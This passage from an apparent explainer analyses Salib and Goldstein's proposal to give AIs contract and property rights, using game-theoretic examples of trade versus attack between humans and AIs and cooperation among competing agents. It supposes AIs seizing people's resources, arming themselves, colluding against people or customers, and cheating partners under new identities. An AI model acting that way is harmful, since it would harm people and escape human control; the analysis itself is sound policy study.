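Each side now does better to trade with a peaceful partner than to attack it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. With these numbers, each side should trade if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 75%. If trade had less than a 95% chance of continuing each year, peace would be worth less than 5,000 and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

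Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. In this example, trade alone doesn't make cooperation dominant, and each side also needs some reason to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law can help here too, by giving millions of people a common expectation about how to behave.

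### Objections to AI rights

The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still trade even if AIs became better at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 20 meals, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 2 meals. To make a meal, the AI gives up 5 units of research, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI trades 2 units of research for each meal, it saves 3 units per meal, and the person gets 4 units an hour instead of 1.

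This shows that trade is possible, but not that it is worth more than theft. The AI gains 6 units an hour by trading with this person. If the land and energy that support the person could produce 10 units of research an hour, the AI would gain more by taking them, unless doing so used up too many resources or was too risky. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs strong enough to reliably defeat humanity might not need anything from people. They intend their proposal for the period when both sides can still hurt each other, which they expect to be long.

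Rights could also make AIs more dangerous. An AI that earns money can spend it on computers or allies, so people and AIs could both become rich and heavily armed. If AIs were growing stronger, people might want to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein seem too optimistic in thinking that gains from trade avoid this problem, because a side in decline can prefer war even to a very profitable peace if it doubts that it will keep receiving its share.

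The model has only two players, humans and AIs, although there are billions of people and may be many different AIs. Some people might profit from trade with AIs while others lose their jobs, and the losers could vote to abolish AI rights. AIs could also use contracts with each other against people, as the agents in the Gifting game did against the player who couldn't sign. Courts already refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements between companies, and would have to do the same with collusive agreements between AIs.

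However, property could make AIs easier to regulate. A fine wouldn't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted, but it could deter one with savings. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as a foundation for legal duties. They don't claim that rights alone would prevent a catastrophe.

### When competing agents have reason to cooperate

Many AIs might compete for customers, computers and influence for a long time without any of them winning outright. Competition can lead to cooperation, since a group that works together often beats rivals who work alone. But AIs also gain by cheating unless others can detect it and respond.

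Suppose an agent can gain 30 by cheating a partner, while each honest deal is worth 5 to it. If it expected four more deals with that partner, it loses only 20 and comes out ahead. But if the victim warns nine other partners who had also each planned four deals, the agent loses 200 in total. Anthropic points out that today's agents usually have no reputation to lose. An agent that can start again under a new name could cheat every time, so reputations would have to be tied to something lasting, such as the agent's owner or a deposit it forfeits if it cheats.

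AIs have some advantages here because they can remember every deal, exchange information quickly and monitor each other constantly. But they may find less to trade than people do. Ann and Ben gained from their trade because each cared more about a different piece of land. Two AIs whose only goal was to each control as much computing power as possible would have no such difference to exploit.

Good memory and constant monitoring help agents keep any kind of agreement, including one to overcharge customers. A market where nobody dares to break an agreement could therefore be very productive or completely rigged. To protect customers, regulators may sometimes have to make cooperation harder, for instance by delaying the publication of competitors' prices.

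Cooperation also depends on how power is distributed. An agent that can't defeat all the others has a reason to keep its agreements, even if it is selfish, because those it threatens can join forces against it. AIs may be closely matched with each other but much stronger than people. They would then have good reasons to treat each other fairly, but people could count on fair treatment only as long as they had something to offer or some AIs were willing to defend them.
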